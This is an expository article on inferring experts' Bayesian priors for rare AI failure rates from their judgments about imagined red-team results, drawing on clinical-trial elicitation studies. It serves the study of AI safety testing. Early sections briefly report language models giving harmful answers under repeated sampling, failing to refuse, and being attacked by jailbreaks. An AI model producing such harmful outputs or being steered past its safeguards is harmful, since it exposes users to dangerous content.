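# Inferring Expert Priors on AI Failure Rates from Judgments about Hypothetical Test Results

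## Failure rates, priors and posteriors

An expert prior on an AI failure rate is a probability distribution that describes an expert's beliefs, before seeing any test results, about how often an AI system will fail. Statisticians can elicit such a distribution in several ways. One, which biostatisticians devised for clinical trials, is to ask the expert what they would conclude from a series of imagined results and then infer the prior that best explains the answers. No published study appears to have applied this method to AI. It is worth considering because even a large set of tests provides little information about how often rare failures occur.

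Suppose a red team attacks a language model before its developer releases it. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The team runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures. Someone at the company or at a regulator must then estimate how often the model will fail once the public has it.

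The failure rate, written θ, is the probability that one test or use, drawn from a stated population, ends in a defined failure. The rate among ordinary customers' questions differs from the rate among jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. The definition of failure can also change the rate considerably. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models on 9,000 outputs each under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful outputs, while the broadest adds non-refusals and gibberish. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but 14.14% of its outputs were non-refusals. These outputs count as failures under the broadest definition but not under the strictest.

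The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, so even very small rates matter when a model is used heavily. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a one-in-a-million failure rate and a million queries a day will produce about one harmful output daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

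The gap also appears in practice. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several small open models, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. A tester who had stopped at one answer per request would have badly misjudged this model, though larger models may well do better.

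### What 1,000 clean tests establish

Call a series of tests with no observed failure a clean run. If each test fails independently with probability θ, a clean run of n tests has probability (1 − θ)^n. To get a 95% upper bound, find the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

For small θ, the logarithm of the left side is about −nθ, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the solution is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report zero complications, for series of more than 30 patients. For 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 failures in 1,000 uses. A bound of one in a million would take three million clean tests.

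At the other end there is no bound worth having. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply a standard exact confidence interval, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to a language model's outputs on a fixed prompt. When no harmful output appears, the lower limit is zero, whatever the number of samples. (The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is a little higher than 3/n, about 0.0037 for 1,000 tests, because the interval reserves half of the 5% for the other side.)

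Failure rates of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 2,000,000 both fall inside that range. A run of 1,000 tests comes out clean about 61% of the time at the higher rate and 99.95% of the time at the lower one. A clean run therefore favors the lower rate by a factor of only about 1.65, which is very weak evidence. But at a million uses a day, the higher rate means an average of 500 failures a day, and the lower one means a failure every two days. Confidence that the model has the lower rate would have to come from something other than the tests.

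All of this generously assumes that the tests are independent draws from the population of interest. Red-teamers deliberately look for failures rather than choosing their tests at random.

### Bayes' rule and the beta prior

Bayesian statistics makes the outside information explicit as a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate before anyone sees the test results. The likelihood is the probability of the observed results for each possible failure rate; for a clean run, it is the (1 − θ)^n above. The posterior is the distribution after taking the results into account. Under Bayes' rule, it is found by multiplying the prior by the likelihood at every value of θ, then rescaling so that the total probability is one. Someone who thought the two rates above were equally likely and the only possibilities would give the lower rate a 62% chance after the clean run.

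Real failure rates are not limited to two values. The usual prior for a rate between 0 and 1 is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a+b). Its attraction is that updating takes no more than addition. The likelihood of x failures in n tests is proportional to θ^x(1 − θ)^(n−x), and multiplying the two expressions just adds the exponents:

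Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

The posterior mean is therefore (*a* + *x*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret the prior as equivalent to having seen *a* events in *a* + *b* cases. The prior's strength is *a* + *b*, the number of imaginary tests it is equivalent to.

Suppose one expert holds a Beta(1, 999) prior, with a mean of 1 in 1,000, and another holds a Beta(1, 99,999) prior, with a mean of 1 in 100,000. Both see the same 1,000 tests with no failures. The first expert's posterior mean is then 1 in 2,000 and the second's is 1 in 101,000. At a million uses a day, the first expects about 500 failures a day and the second about 10. The tests halved the first expert's estimate and lowered the second's by about 1%, and the two estimates still differ by a factor of about 50.

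Several standard priors are meant to express no opinion, but Winkler and colleagues show that they give different results when the count of events is zero, so choosing one of them does not avoid this problem. After 1,000 clean tests, the posterior mean is about 1 in 1,000 under the flat prior Beta(1, 1) and about 1 in 2,000 under Beta(0.5, 0.5). For Beta(0, 0), the formula gives zero. The first two priors also put half their probability on failure rates above 50%, and nobody believes such rates are that likely for a model ready for release.

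Using the 3/n bound as the cautious option can also make a real risk look too small. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate, and no false positive had yet occurred. With a Beta(1, 999) prior, which drew on medical experts' advice, the posterior mean for that rate was 1 in 14,000, and the probability that she had the disorder was 5.3%. With the 3/n figure, it was 1.8%. The high estimate of the false-positive rate made the illness look about a third as likely as it was on the available information.

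The posterior mean was the right number for that calculation because it is the probability that the next healthy baby tests positive. Similarly, the expected number of failures for a released model is the number of uses times the posterior mean, not times an upper bound on the failure rate.

### How statisticians elicit a prior

When past data are thin, the prior usually comes from an expert. Elicitation is a structured procedure for turning an expert's judgment into probabilities. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) stress in *Prior knowledge elicitation* that it includes the computation as well as the interview, since experts rarely provide a finished distribution.

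Expert elicitation is often used in clinical trials. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications and found that the histogram, or "chips and bins", method is popular. The range of possible values is divided into bins, and the expert distributes chips among them, putting more in the bins that seem more likely to contain the true value. Experts find this intuitive, but the facilitator has to choose the range and the bins beforehand, and those choices can influence the answer. This is a serious concern for a failure rate that might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million.

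Analysts can avoid bins by asking for quantiles instead. The expert names a value that the true rate has, say, a 75% chance of exceeding, then perhaps another for a different percentage, and the analyst finds the distribution that fits. Analysts often ask for more quantiles than are needed to fit the distribution. The answers then rarely fit one distribution exactly, so the analyst chooses the one with the smallest squared errors. Mikkola and colleagues consider the extra quantiles desirable because people's answers are imprecise, and an approximate fit to several may represent an expert better than an exact fit to two.

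A third approach is to ask experts about things they could observe, rather than about the model's parameters. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* describes its use in a trial of pyrimethamine, a drug meant to prevent toxoplasmosis in people with HIV. The analysis needed a prior for a hazard ratio, which is hard to judge directly, so the statisticians asked five experts for the probability that a patient on placebo would develop the infection or die within two years. The experts then drew a distribution for the same probability for a patient on the drug, and the statisticians converted these drawings into the prior.

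Whichever route the analyst takes, the expert has to describe their own uncertainty, and people are bad at this. Ouyang, Eng and colleagues (2024), in *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments*, give the example of a forecaster who is comfortable putting the chance of rain at 20% but reluctant to say they are 90% certain that the chance lies between 10% and 30%. The second statement is a judgment about how good the first guess is. Morgan and colleagues likewise report that experts are poor at giving standard deviations and find it easier to give most likely values than the tails of a distribution. Experts will still answer such questions if asked, but Mikkola and colleagues warn that the answers may rest on very superficial thinking.

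### The MYPAN trial

The MYPAN trial in childhood polyarteritis nodosa is an example of conventional elicitation done with unusual care. The disease inflames the blood vessels and affects about one child in a million. The trial was designed to compare the standard drug, cyclophosphamide, with the less toxic mycophenolate mofetil. According to *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* (Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues, 2015), a conventional trial would have needed 513 children on each drug and well over 30 years to recruit them. The organizers expected to find only 40 children in four years, so the prior would strongly influence the trial's conclusions.

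Fifteen specialists met for two days. They practiced first on a glass jar of 60 pink and black wooden blocks, guessing the proportion of pink ones, and then watched a screen update the distribution as volunteers drew blocks from a bag. After that each expert answered four main questions:

1. What is the remission rate at six months on cyclophosphamide?
2. What rate are you 75% sure that the true one exceeds?
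3. What is the chance that the rate on mycophenolate is higher?
4. What is the chance that the rate on cyclophosphamide is higher by more than 10 percentage points?

Each expert then saw the fitted curves, discussed them with a statistician and could change their answers. Afterwards, the group debated and reached consensus values of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3.

The first two answers determine the prior for cyclophosphamide. In *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2014) took 0.7 as the mode of a Beta(a, b) distribution, (a − 1)/(a + b − 2), and 0.5 as its 25th percentile. Solving the two equations gives Beta(3.6, 2.1), which has a mean of 0.63 and 90% of its probability between 0.30 and 0.91.

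The statisticians also told the experts how many patients' worth of information their opinion amounted to, its effective sample size. For cyclophosphamide this was five patients. (The sum a + b is slightly different, 5.7, because Hampson and colleagues calculated on the log-odds scale.) The experts' opinion about the relative merits of the two drugs was much firmer, equivalent to 39 patients on each, even after they had seen its effective sample size and toned it down. On the second day the experts judged the relevance of a related trial, mostly in adults, and then learned its results. Data from its 70 patients on cyclophosphamide raised the effective sample size for that drug from 5 to 17.

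The second question could also work for an AI failure rate, at least in principle. The first would be of little use, because Beta(1, 999) and Beta(1, 99,999) both peak at zero, so two experts whose estimates differ a hundredfold would give the same "most likely" rate. Errors in the experts' answers also matter more for AI failure rates. Even a trial of 40 patients soon outweighs a prior equivalent to five patients, but 1,000 tests without a failure barely change a prior equivalent to 100,000 tests, so almost all of any error in eliciting that prior remains in the posterior.

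### Coherence

During the MYPAN meeting, the statisticians showed the experts how imaginary trial results would change their prior. For instance, if 14 of 20 children on cyclophosphamide went into remission, the data from that arm alone would change the prior from Beta(3.6, 2.1) to Beta(17.6, 8.1) and raise its mean from 0.63 to 0.68. The experts could object if this looked wrong, but the software did the updating. In the prior-from-posteriors (PfP) method of Ouyang and colleagues, the experts instead do the updating in their heads, and the software infers the prior.

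Inferring a prior from an expert's answers only makes sense if the answers are coherent, meaning that a single prior, updated by Bayes' rule, fits them all. Suppose an expert puts a model's failure rate at 1 in 1,000 before testing and at 1 in 2,000 after 1,000 clean tests (tests without a failure). The only beta prior that fits is Beta(1, 999), which implies an estimate of 1 in 10,000 after 9,000 clean tests. If the expert says 1 in 3,000 instead, no beta prior fits all three answers, though a prior of another shape might. If the expert's estimate rises as the number of clean tests grows, no prior of any shape fits. Ouyang and colleagues also look for prior-posterior coherence, which means that the posterior computed from the elicited prior matches what the expert actually believes after seeing the data. They call this the "litmus test" of whether an elicited prior is really the expert's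 own.

So we need to find out whether AI experts' answers about imagined red-team results would fit one prior and, if so, whether that prior would be what the experts believe.

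## Inferring a prior from judgments about imagined results

### Origins of the idea

You can measure how strongly you believe a claim by imagining evidence that would leave you undecided about it, then calculating what you must have believed beforehand. The statistician I. J. Good called this the device of imaginary results. The forum post *I need help* goes through the version in E. T. Jaynes's textbook, where the claim is that a Mr. Smith has telepathic powers. Suppose Smith tries to read the results of coin tosses from someone's mind, and ten correct answers in a row would leave you undecided. A perfect telepath would always get all ten right, while a guesser would do so on average once in 1,024 attempts. The ten answers therefore multiply the odds of telepathy by 1,024. If the odds are even afterwards, they must have been 1 to 1,024 before, a figure few people could have given if asked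 for it directly.

Good argued for this approach in a discussion with other statisticians, published in 1962 as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. In discussing experiments on extrasensory perception, he said that an experimenter should think through a great many possible results in advance and choose a single prior that gives consistent conclusions whatever happens. He conceded that this might be very difficult and could go wrong. Someone might decide beforehand that even a result with a 1 in 10 billion probability under pure chance would not convince them, but "after it really happened, you might begin to doubt your original judgements".

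C. B. Winsten described the procedure in reverse. An interviewer shows someone how strongly various results would favor one hypothesis over another, asks which result would make the two equally credible, and deduces the weights the person must have given the hypotheses at the start. Winsten thought it was wrong to call this an application of Bayes' theorem, because the weights only summarize how a person reacts to evidence. L. J. Savage, a leading advocate of subjective probability, replied that for anyone who takes consistency very seriously "it is equally legitimate to argue in either direction". That condition matters because, if someone's judgments are inconsistent, the prior they would state can differ from the one their imagined conclusions imply, and Bayes' rule does not determine which one is theirs.

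Philosophers have used the same reversal to ask what people ought to believe. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, sums it up as "Think ahead, work backward", which means deciding which posteriors would be reasonable and then seeing what they require of the prior. Lin traces the idea to work by Freedman and Carnap in 1963 and Shimony in 1970. Elicitation is more modest because it aims only to find out what a particular expert actually believes.

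In 1967 Robert Winkler used imagined data in two practical methods for eliciting a prior for a proportion. In the method of hypothetical future samples, people say how an imagined sample would change their estimate. In the method of equivalent prior samples, they say how large a sample their existing knowledge is equivalent to, which states the prior strength directly. Hahn's *Re-examining informative prior elicitation through the lens of MCMC* counts Winkler's work among the early exceptions to a later habit of fitting experts' opinions to whichever family of priors made the calculations easy.

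Garthwaite and Dickey (1990), in *An Elicitation Method for Multiple Linear Regression Models*, used one imagined result to elicit a variance. They designed their method for industrial chemists, and part of it concerns how much the yield of a process varies between identical experiments. The chemist first gives a median for the difference between two such yields, a value that the real difference is as likely to exceed as not. Suppose the median is 10 grams. The chemist then imagines that the difference was 5 grams and gives a new median for the next pair of experiments. The less the chemist knows about the process, the more this result should lower the median. A formula converts the size of the change into degrees of freedom, which measure how much information the original estimate rests on.

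When the expert knows a lot, a small change in the answer greatly changes the inferred degrees of freedom. With a starting median of 10 grams, a new median of 6.5 implies 1 degree of freedom, 9.6 implies 10, 9.8 implies 20 and 9.9 implies 50. A chemist who rounds to the nearest gram would give the same answer in the last three cases. Garthwaite and Dickey acknowledge the problem but consider it minor for their purposes, because the exact number of degrees of freedom matters most when it is small. The problem would matter more for a prior on a rare failure rate, which may carry as much information as 100,000 tests.

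They stopped at one imagined result because experiments had found that people revise their opinions too little when given hypothetical data. An earlier method, published by Kadane and colleagues in 1980, used a series of imagined data sets. Elfadaly and Garthwaite, in *Eliciting a Prior Distribution for the Error Variance in Normal Linear Models*, later used a series again, partly because some experts had said that a single result was too inconsequential to affect their beliefs. Their program presents five data sets, containing 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 differences. Each data set includes all the data in the one before, so the expert never has to forget earlier data. Each data set also gives a separate estimate of the degrees of freedom. The expert can revise any answer that seems inconsistent with the others, and the program then averages the estimates.

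That procedure has much in common with the prior-from-posteriors method. For example, both collect more answers than they need to determine a prior, and both let experts revise their answers. But Elfadaly and Garthwaite's program accepts only answers within the range that a permitted prior could produce. This prevents gross inconsistencies, so the program can't be used to measure how often experts would otherwise produce them.

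An analyst does not need imagined data when people have already published their conclusions. Ikefuji, Magnus and Yamagata (2024), in *Revealing priors from posteriors with an application to inflation forecasting*, used data and inflation forecasts to infer the prior beliefs of policy makers at the Bank of England and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, for periods that included the Brexit referendum and the Covid-19 lockdown. Most experts leave no such record, so the analyst has to ask them about imagined data.

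### The prior-from-posteriors method

In the method of Ouyang and colleagues, the expert gives one number for each imagined result, or scenario. The number is an envisioned posterior judgment: the expert's best estimate of the unknown quantity if that result were real. At no point does the expert give a range or a level of confidence. The procedure has five steps:

1. The analyst writes the scenarios, including one with no data.
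2. The expert gives a best estimate for each.
3. The analyst chooses a family of priors and works out what posterior mean each prior in the family would give in each scenario.
4. A computer finds the prior whose posterior means lie closest to the expert's answers.
5. The analyst shows the expert where the answers and the fitted values differ, and the expert may revise the answers.

Closeness can be measured in various ways. Ouyang and colleagues use the root mean square discrepancy, or RMSD. For K scenarios,

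RMSD = √[(1/K) × Σ(answer − posterior mean)²]

An RMSD of zero means that a single prior reproduces all the answers exactly. Squaring gives large discrepancies much more influence than small ones.

Their application concerned an average change in walking distance, and they assumed that both the data and the prior were normal, with the familiar bell-shaped curve. Let μ₀ be the prior mean and τ₀ the prior's precision, which is one divided by its variance. If the scenario shows an average change of ȳ among n patients, and individual observations have variance s², the posterior mean is

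(τ₀μ₀ + nȳ/s²) / (τ₀ + n/s²)

This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed change. It is easier to interpret after multiplying the top and bottom by s² and writing n₀ for s²τ₀:

(n₀μ₀ + nȳ) / (n₀ + n)

Here n₀ is the prior strength, counted in patients. Two answers are enough to find μ₀ and n₀. Suppose an expert expects a change of −10 meters with no data, and would expect −7.5 meters after seeing no change among 30 patients. The first answer is μ₀. The second is a quarter of the way from −10 to the observed value of 0, so the 30 patients had a quarter of the total weight, and n₀ is 90.

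The more confident an expert is, the less the imagined results will change their estimate, so the method can infer the expert's uncertainty without asking about it. Any further answers serve as checks because they should give the same n₀, and the RMSD measures how inconsistent the answers are.

The uncertainty in meters is the prior's standard deviation (SD), s/√n₀, which depends on how much individual patients vary (s) as well as on the expert's answers. Ouyang and colleagues had to supply s themselves.

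### The Walk 'n Watch pilot

The method's only published test is a pilot with ten clinicians. A library catalogue still listed the paper by Ouyang and colleagues as a preprint in March 2026, and no journal version appears to exist.

The setting was Walk 'n Watch, a trial of a structured exercise program for people recovering from a stroke in hospital. Its main outcome was how far a patient could walk in six minutes. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all twelve hospitals began with their usual care and every four months three more, chosen at random, switched to the program. Patients who arrive later in such a trial are more likely to receive the program, so any general improvement or decline over time gets mixed up with the program's effect. Adjusting for a possible trend removes much of the trial's statistical power, even if there is no trend. An informative prior on the trend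 can recover some of that power.

The experts therefore gave their opinions on the trend, not the program. The question was how much the average result under usual care changed from 2021 to 2022, after allowing for patients' age, sex and initial walking ability. The pandemic had affected care, so the experts had reason to expect some change.

Two of the ten were physicians and eight were physical therapists. Four worked at hospitals in the trial. Eight had a master's degree or doctorate, though most would have left statistical analysis to a statistician. None had seen any outcome data from the trial. Ouyang and colleagues gave them no training in probability because they wanted to see where people would have trouble.

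Each clinician received a written questionnaire with 16 scenarios. The first had no data. The other 15 combined three sample sizes (10, 30 and 100 patients in each year) with five observed changes (0, +10, −10, +30 and −30 meters). In one scenario, a random sample of 10 patients improved by an average of 140 meters in 2021, and another sample of 10 improved by an average of 130 meters in 2022. The clinician then estimated how much the average had changed in the whole population of eligible patients.

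The first round of answers varied widely in coherence, with RMSDs from 1.2 to 21.7 meters and a median of 5.8. The fitted priors also varied widely, with means from −30.8 to 3.8 meters and SDs from 0.2 to 118.6 meters. Expert 10, who had both the largest SD and the largest RMSD, had apparently misunderstood the task.

Ouyang and colleagues then sent every expert written feedback, explaining that a consistent answer lies between the expert's no-data estimate and the observed change, and should move closer to the observed change as the sample grows. They also gave each expert a table and a plot comparing the expert's answers with the fitted values, and explained which answers fitted badly and why. The trial's lead investigator offered to discuss the feedback, and three people attended virtual meetings. In the second round, each expert could see all their answers together in a table, which several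 said made inconsistencies much easier to spot.

Seven of the ten sent in revised answers. The table gives the fitted prior mean, its SD and the RMSD, all in meters, before and after revision.

| Expert | Mean before | Mean after | SD before | SD after | RMSD before | RMSD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | not revised | 10.4 | not revised | 1.3 | not revised |
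| 3 | −30.8 | −30.9 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | −9.4 | not revised | 11.6 | not revised | 3.4 | not revised |
| 5 | 3.8 | not revised | 20.9 | not revised | 5.5 | not revised |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 32.2 | 40.9 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 15.2 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 8 | −2.6 | −3.3 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| 9 | −15.8 | −12 | 16 | 15.5 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | −26.7 | 118.6 | 21.3 | 21.7 | 3.7 |

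Among the seven who revised, the median RMSD fell from 6.1 to 2.8 meters. Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement dramatic and say the priors themselves were only modestly different, apart from expert 10's. But expert 7's prior also changed more than modestly. Its mean stayed at zero, but its SD fell by about half. Because prior strength varies with the inverse square of the SD, the prior became equivalent to data from about four times as many patients as before.

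### Expert 9's answers

Ouyang and colleagues published all of one expert's initial answers, so readers can check how the fit works. With no data, expert 9 expected a change of −10 meters, and the fitted value was −15.8. The other 15 answers are below, with the fitted values in parentheses.

| Observed change (meters) | 10 patients a year | 30 patients a year | 100 patients a year |
|---|---|---|---|
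| −30 | −10 (−17.7) | −20 (−20.4) | −35 (−24.5) |
| −10 | −20 (−15.0) | −15 (−13.9) | −15 (−12.2) |
| 0 | −10 (−13.6) | −40 (−10.7) | −5 (−6.1) |
| +10 | −5 (−12.3) | −5 (−7.5) | 5 (0.0) |
| +30 | −5 (−9.5) | 0 (−1.1) | 10 (12.3) |

For 30 patients a year and no observed change, the expert estimated −40 meters, a much larger decline than either the data or the expert's own starting estimate would suggest. For the same result, the expert answered −10 with 10 patients and −5 with 100, so the −40 looks more like a slip than what the expert believed.

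The discrepancy for that scenario is 29.3 meters, and its square is 858. The squares for all 16 scenarios add up to 1,221, so this one answer contributes 70% of the total. Refitting the model without it reduces the RMSD from 8.7 to about 4.5 meters but hardly changes the prior, whose mean goes from −15.8 to about −13.4 meters and whose SD goes from 16 to about 17. A single bad answer can thus produce a high RMSD while having little effect on the prior, so it would be wrong to discard an expert because of a high RMSD alone.

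The remaining answers are not all consistent with each other. With 10 patients a year, the expert estimated −20 meters after an observed change of −10, but only −10 meters after an observed change of −30. Under the normal model for the data, no prior could produce both estimates, because a lower observation never raises the posterior mean.

The feedback on these answers was not entirely consistent either. For an observed change of −10 meters among 10 patients, the recommended answer in the written comments was −10, since the data exactly matched the expert's starting estimate, but the fitted value in the accompanying table was −15. They differed because the comments were based on the expert's no-data answer of −10, while the fitted value was based on a starting estimate of −15.8, inferred from all the answers together.

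In a related objection, Hahn argues that making later answers conform to earlier ones makes sense only if the earlier answers were accurate. Ouyang and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they fit all 16 answers at once and told experts they could also revise the no-data estimate. But all their examples of consistent answers start from the no-data estimate. Expert 9's revised answers gave a prior mean of −12 meters, which was closer to the expert's original no-data answer than the prior mean from the first fit.

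### Better fit and better priors

Expert 1 ended with a perfect RMSD of zero and a prior SD of zero, which means that the expert answered "no change" in every scenario, even when 100 patients a year showed an average change of 30 meters. Judging by the first-round figures, the expert seems to have changed little to reach this result. An answer of −5 meters with no data and 0 in all the other scenarios would produce the published first-round mean of −0.3, SD of 0.2 and RMSD of 1.2, though other answers might produce the same figures.

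Ouyang and colleagues doubted whether expert 1's certainty could be justified. With this prior, the analysis would have treated the trend as known to be zero. If walking distances under usual care had in fact changed, the analysis would not have corrected for any of that change, which could have distorted the estimate of the program's effect.

An expert at the opposite extreme, who copied the observed change into every box, would also have an RMSD near zero, with a very large prior SD. Both experts' answers would be coherent, even though neither expert had thought much about stroke rehabilitation.

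Most of the pilot's experts avoided these extremes, but their better fit after feedback is still hard to interpret because they had seen the fitted values and a rule of thumb for producing consistent answers. Someone with no knowledge of the subject could start from zero and move a quarter of the way to the data for 10 patients, half the way for 30 and three-quarters of the way for 100. Those answers would have an RMSD of about 0.2 meters, lower than that of anyone in the pilot except expert 1. An expert could therefore have improved greatly by following instructions, without getting a clearer idea of what they believed.

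Ouyang and colleagues report that some experts felt "pressured" to change their answers. Others may have corrected real mistakes. Expert 10 evidently did, and anyone in expert 9's position would want to reconsider the −40. The pilot cannot separate these explanations, because it had no comparison group and introduced the feedback and the new table of answers at the same time. New scenarios, such as one with 60 patients a year, would have helped a little because there would have been no fitted values to copy, but someone applying the rule of thumb would still have passed.

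Greater coherence also did not bring the experts closer together. After revision, experts 1 and 3 were the most coherent, with the two lowest RMSDs. Expert 1 was certain that nothing had changed, but expert 3's prior had a mean of −30.9 meters and an SD of 5.1, which puts zero change about six SDs from the mean, so at least one of them was badly wrong.

Another weakness of the priors' SDs is that the questionnaire gave the average improvement in each year but not how much individual patients varied. Without that, nobody can tell how informative an average of 10 or 30 patients is. The analysis still had to assume a value for this variation, which can be calculated from Expert 9's fitted values. The weight on the data is about 14% for 10 patients a year, 32% for 30 and 61% for 100, and each of these implies a prior strength of about 63 patients. With a prior SD of 16 meters, s must be 16 ×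 √63, or about 127 meters. Because each scenario compares two separate groups of patients, this corresponds to an SD of about 90 meters among the patients in each year.

Clinicians who work with stroke patients may have had a similar figure in mind, but no one asked them. Suppose expert 9 pictured patients who varied half as much. The same 16 answers would then imply a prior SD of 8 meters instead of 16. The feedback told expert 9 that the first-round answers meant being roughly 95% sure that the true change lay between −48 and 16 meters. With the smaller SD, the range would be about −32 to 0, and the expert would seem nearly certain that outcomes had got worse. The RMSD would be the same in both cases, so it could not reveal the error. (A failure rate does not have this particular problem, since the rate and the number of tests together determine how much the results vary.)

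### Imagined results and real ones

Ouyang and colleagues argue that if an expert accepts Bayes' rule and the trial data but rejects the posterior that follows from the elicited prior, then that prior cannot have been what the expert believed. Conventional elicitation stops once it has a prior, so it does not detect such a mismatch. Ouyang and colleagues add that coherence between prior and posterior is necessary for a credible prior but not sufficient.

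The argument works for an expert who updates correctly, but real experts may accept Bayes' rule and still apply it badly. When such an expert rejects the computed posterior, the elicited prior may be wrong, the expert may have made an error in mental arithmetic, or the expert may have a different view of how noisy the data are. The prior-from-posteriors method attributes as much as it can to the prior, so an expert who habitually updates too little will appear to have a strong prior.

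Alhussain and Oakley (2017), in *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances*, had already objected to earlier methods on these grounds. They thought an expert was unlikely to weigh prior knowledge against hypothetical data exactly as Bayes' theorem requires. In particular, the expert might pay too little attention to the sample size. They also doubted that an expert would find hypothetical data credible and respond to them as if they were real.

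Expert 9's answers offer some evidence for the method, because this expert gave larger samples more weight, by roughly the right amount, before receiving any feedback. For each extra meter of observed change, the expert's estimate moved by an average of 0.15 meters with 10 patients a year, 0.35 with 30 and 0.78 with 100. A prior worth 63 patients would give 0.14, 0.32 and 0.61. But the questionnaire grouped the scenarios by sample size and announced each new size, which made sample size hard to overlook. One expert's answers also cannot show how the other nine behaved.

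The worry about credibility looks more serious for expert 3, whose first fitted prior had a mean of −30.8 meters and an SD of 4.3. One scenario had 100 patients a year and an average change of +30 meters. If the analysis used the same value of s for everyone, the probability of a result at least that high was about three in a million under this expert's prior. A sensible clinician who saw such a result in reality would suspect a data-entry error or an unusual group of patients. The questionnaire did not allow for that reaction, because the normal model does not include the possibility that a result is wrong or unrepresentative. Elfadaly and Garthwaite tried to avoid this difficulty by choosing imagined data that differed moderately from the expert's expectations, but not so much that the expert would dismiss them as false. In the pilot, however, all ten experts saw the same scenarios, whatever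 they expected.

Alhussain and Oakley's alternative doesn't require the expert to update. The expert first gives a 5th and a 95th percentile for the population mean. The expert then supposes that the mean is known and judges what proportion of the population would lie within a given interval above it, and the variance is inferred from that judgment. For example, if exam marks have a mean of 60, an expert who is sure that between 25% and 45% of students will score between 60 and 70 must also be sure that the SD lies between 6 and 15 marks. As Alhussain and Oakley admit, the expert still has to suppose something, but only that the expert's own best guess of the mean is right.

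This approach requires the expert to describe the tails of a distribution, which is the kind of question Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid. Alhussain and Oakley note that studies generally find people judge percentiles less accurately the more extreme they are. They ask for the 5th and 95th percentiles anyway because, in their experience, experts can find moderate ones harder to judge. Both tasks are difficult, and the pilot did not compare them. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a comparison using their own measure, RMSD, would be unfair because their method picks the prior in the family with the lowest RMSD.

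A fairer test would use real results. Good warned that someone might change their mind when an imagined result actually happens. The pilot could not detect this, because it measured only whether answers about imagined results agreed with one another. The trial has since finished. The University of British Columbia's web page *Walk ‘n Watch* reports a clinically meaningful improvement in walking endurance under the exercise program, and *Lancet Neurology* published the full results in August 2025. The trial's records for patients under usual care could now provide a real trend to compare with each clinician's prior. Each clinician would need to see that trend and give one answer saying what they now believed. Ouyang and colleagues have not reported asking for this.

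## The arithmetic for rare failures

The prior-from-posteriors method needs only one change to work for a failure rate: a beta prior replaces the normal one. The posterior mean after x failures in n tests is then

(a + x) / (a + b + n)

Engineers already use this model. *Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for reliability engineers, applies a beta prior to pass-or-fail endurance tests. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, built prior assumptions into formulas for the failure probability of software that has passed every test. *Quantifying parameters for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure* addresses how to choose the numbers in the prior, which those formulas leave open.

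### Two answers and a straight line

In a clean run x is zero. If the posterior mean is 1 in N, turning the formula upside down gives

N = (a + b)/a + n/a

This is a straight line in n. It starts at the expert's estimate with no data, and every clean test adds 1/a to N. Two points determine a line, so two answers determine the prior. If the expert says 1 in N₀ with no data and 1 in N₁ after n clean tests, then

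a = n / (N₁ − N₀)

a + b = a × N₀

The earlier expert says 1 in 1,000 with no data and 1 in 2,000 after 1,000 clean tests. N rises by 1,000 over 1,000 tests, so a is 1 and a + b is 1,000, which gives Beta(1, 999). This prior puts 90% of its probability between about 1 in 19,500 and 1 in 330.

A third answer tests the fit. Beta(1, 999) predicts a failure rate of 1 in 11,000 after 10,000 clean tests, because each clean test adds one to N. An answer of 1 in 10,000 would be close enough. Results with failures do not lie on the line, but the general formula covers them. For example, after one failure in 1,000 tests, the posterior mean is 2/2,000, or 1 in 1,000, the same as the expert's prior mean.

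*A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) calls the two-answer version the method of "imagined future data" and suggests using it to check whether a beta prior is accurate at all. The example is a thumbtack that can land on its head or point. You give the probability of heads on the first toss, imagine that it came up heads, and give the probability of heads on the second.

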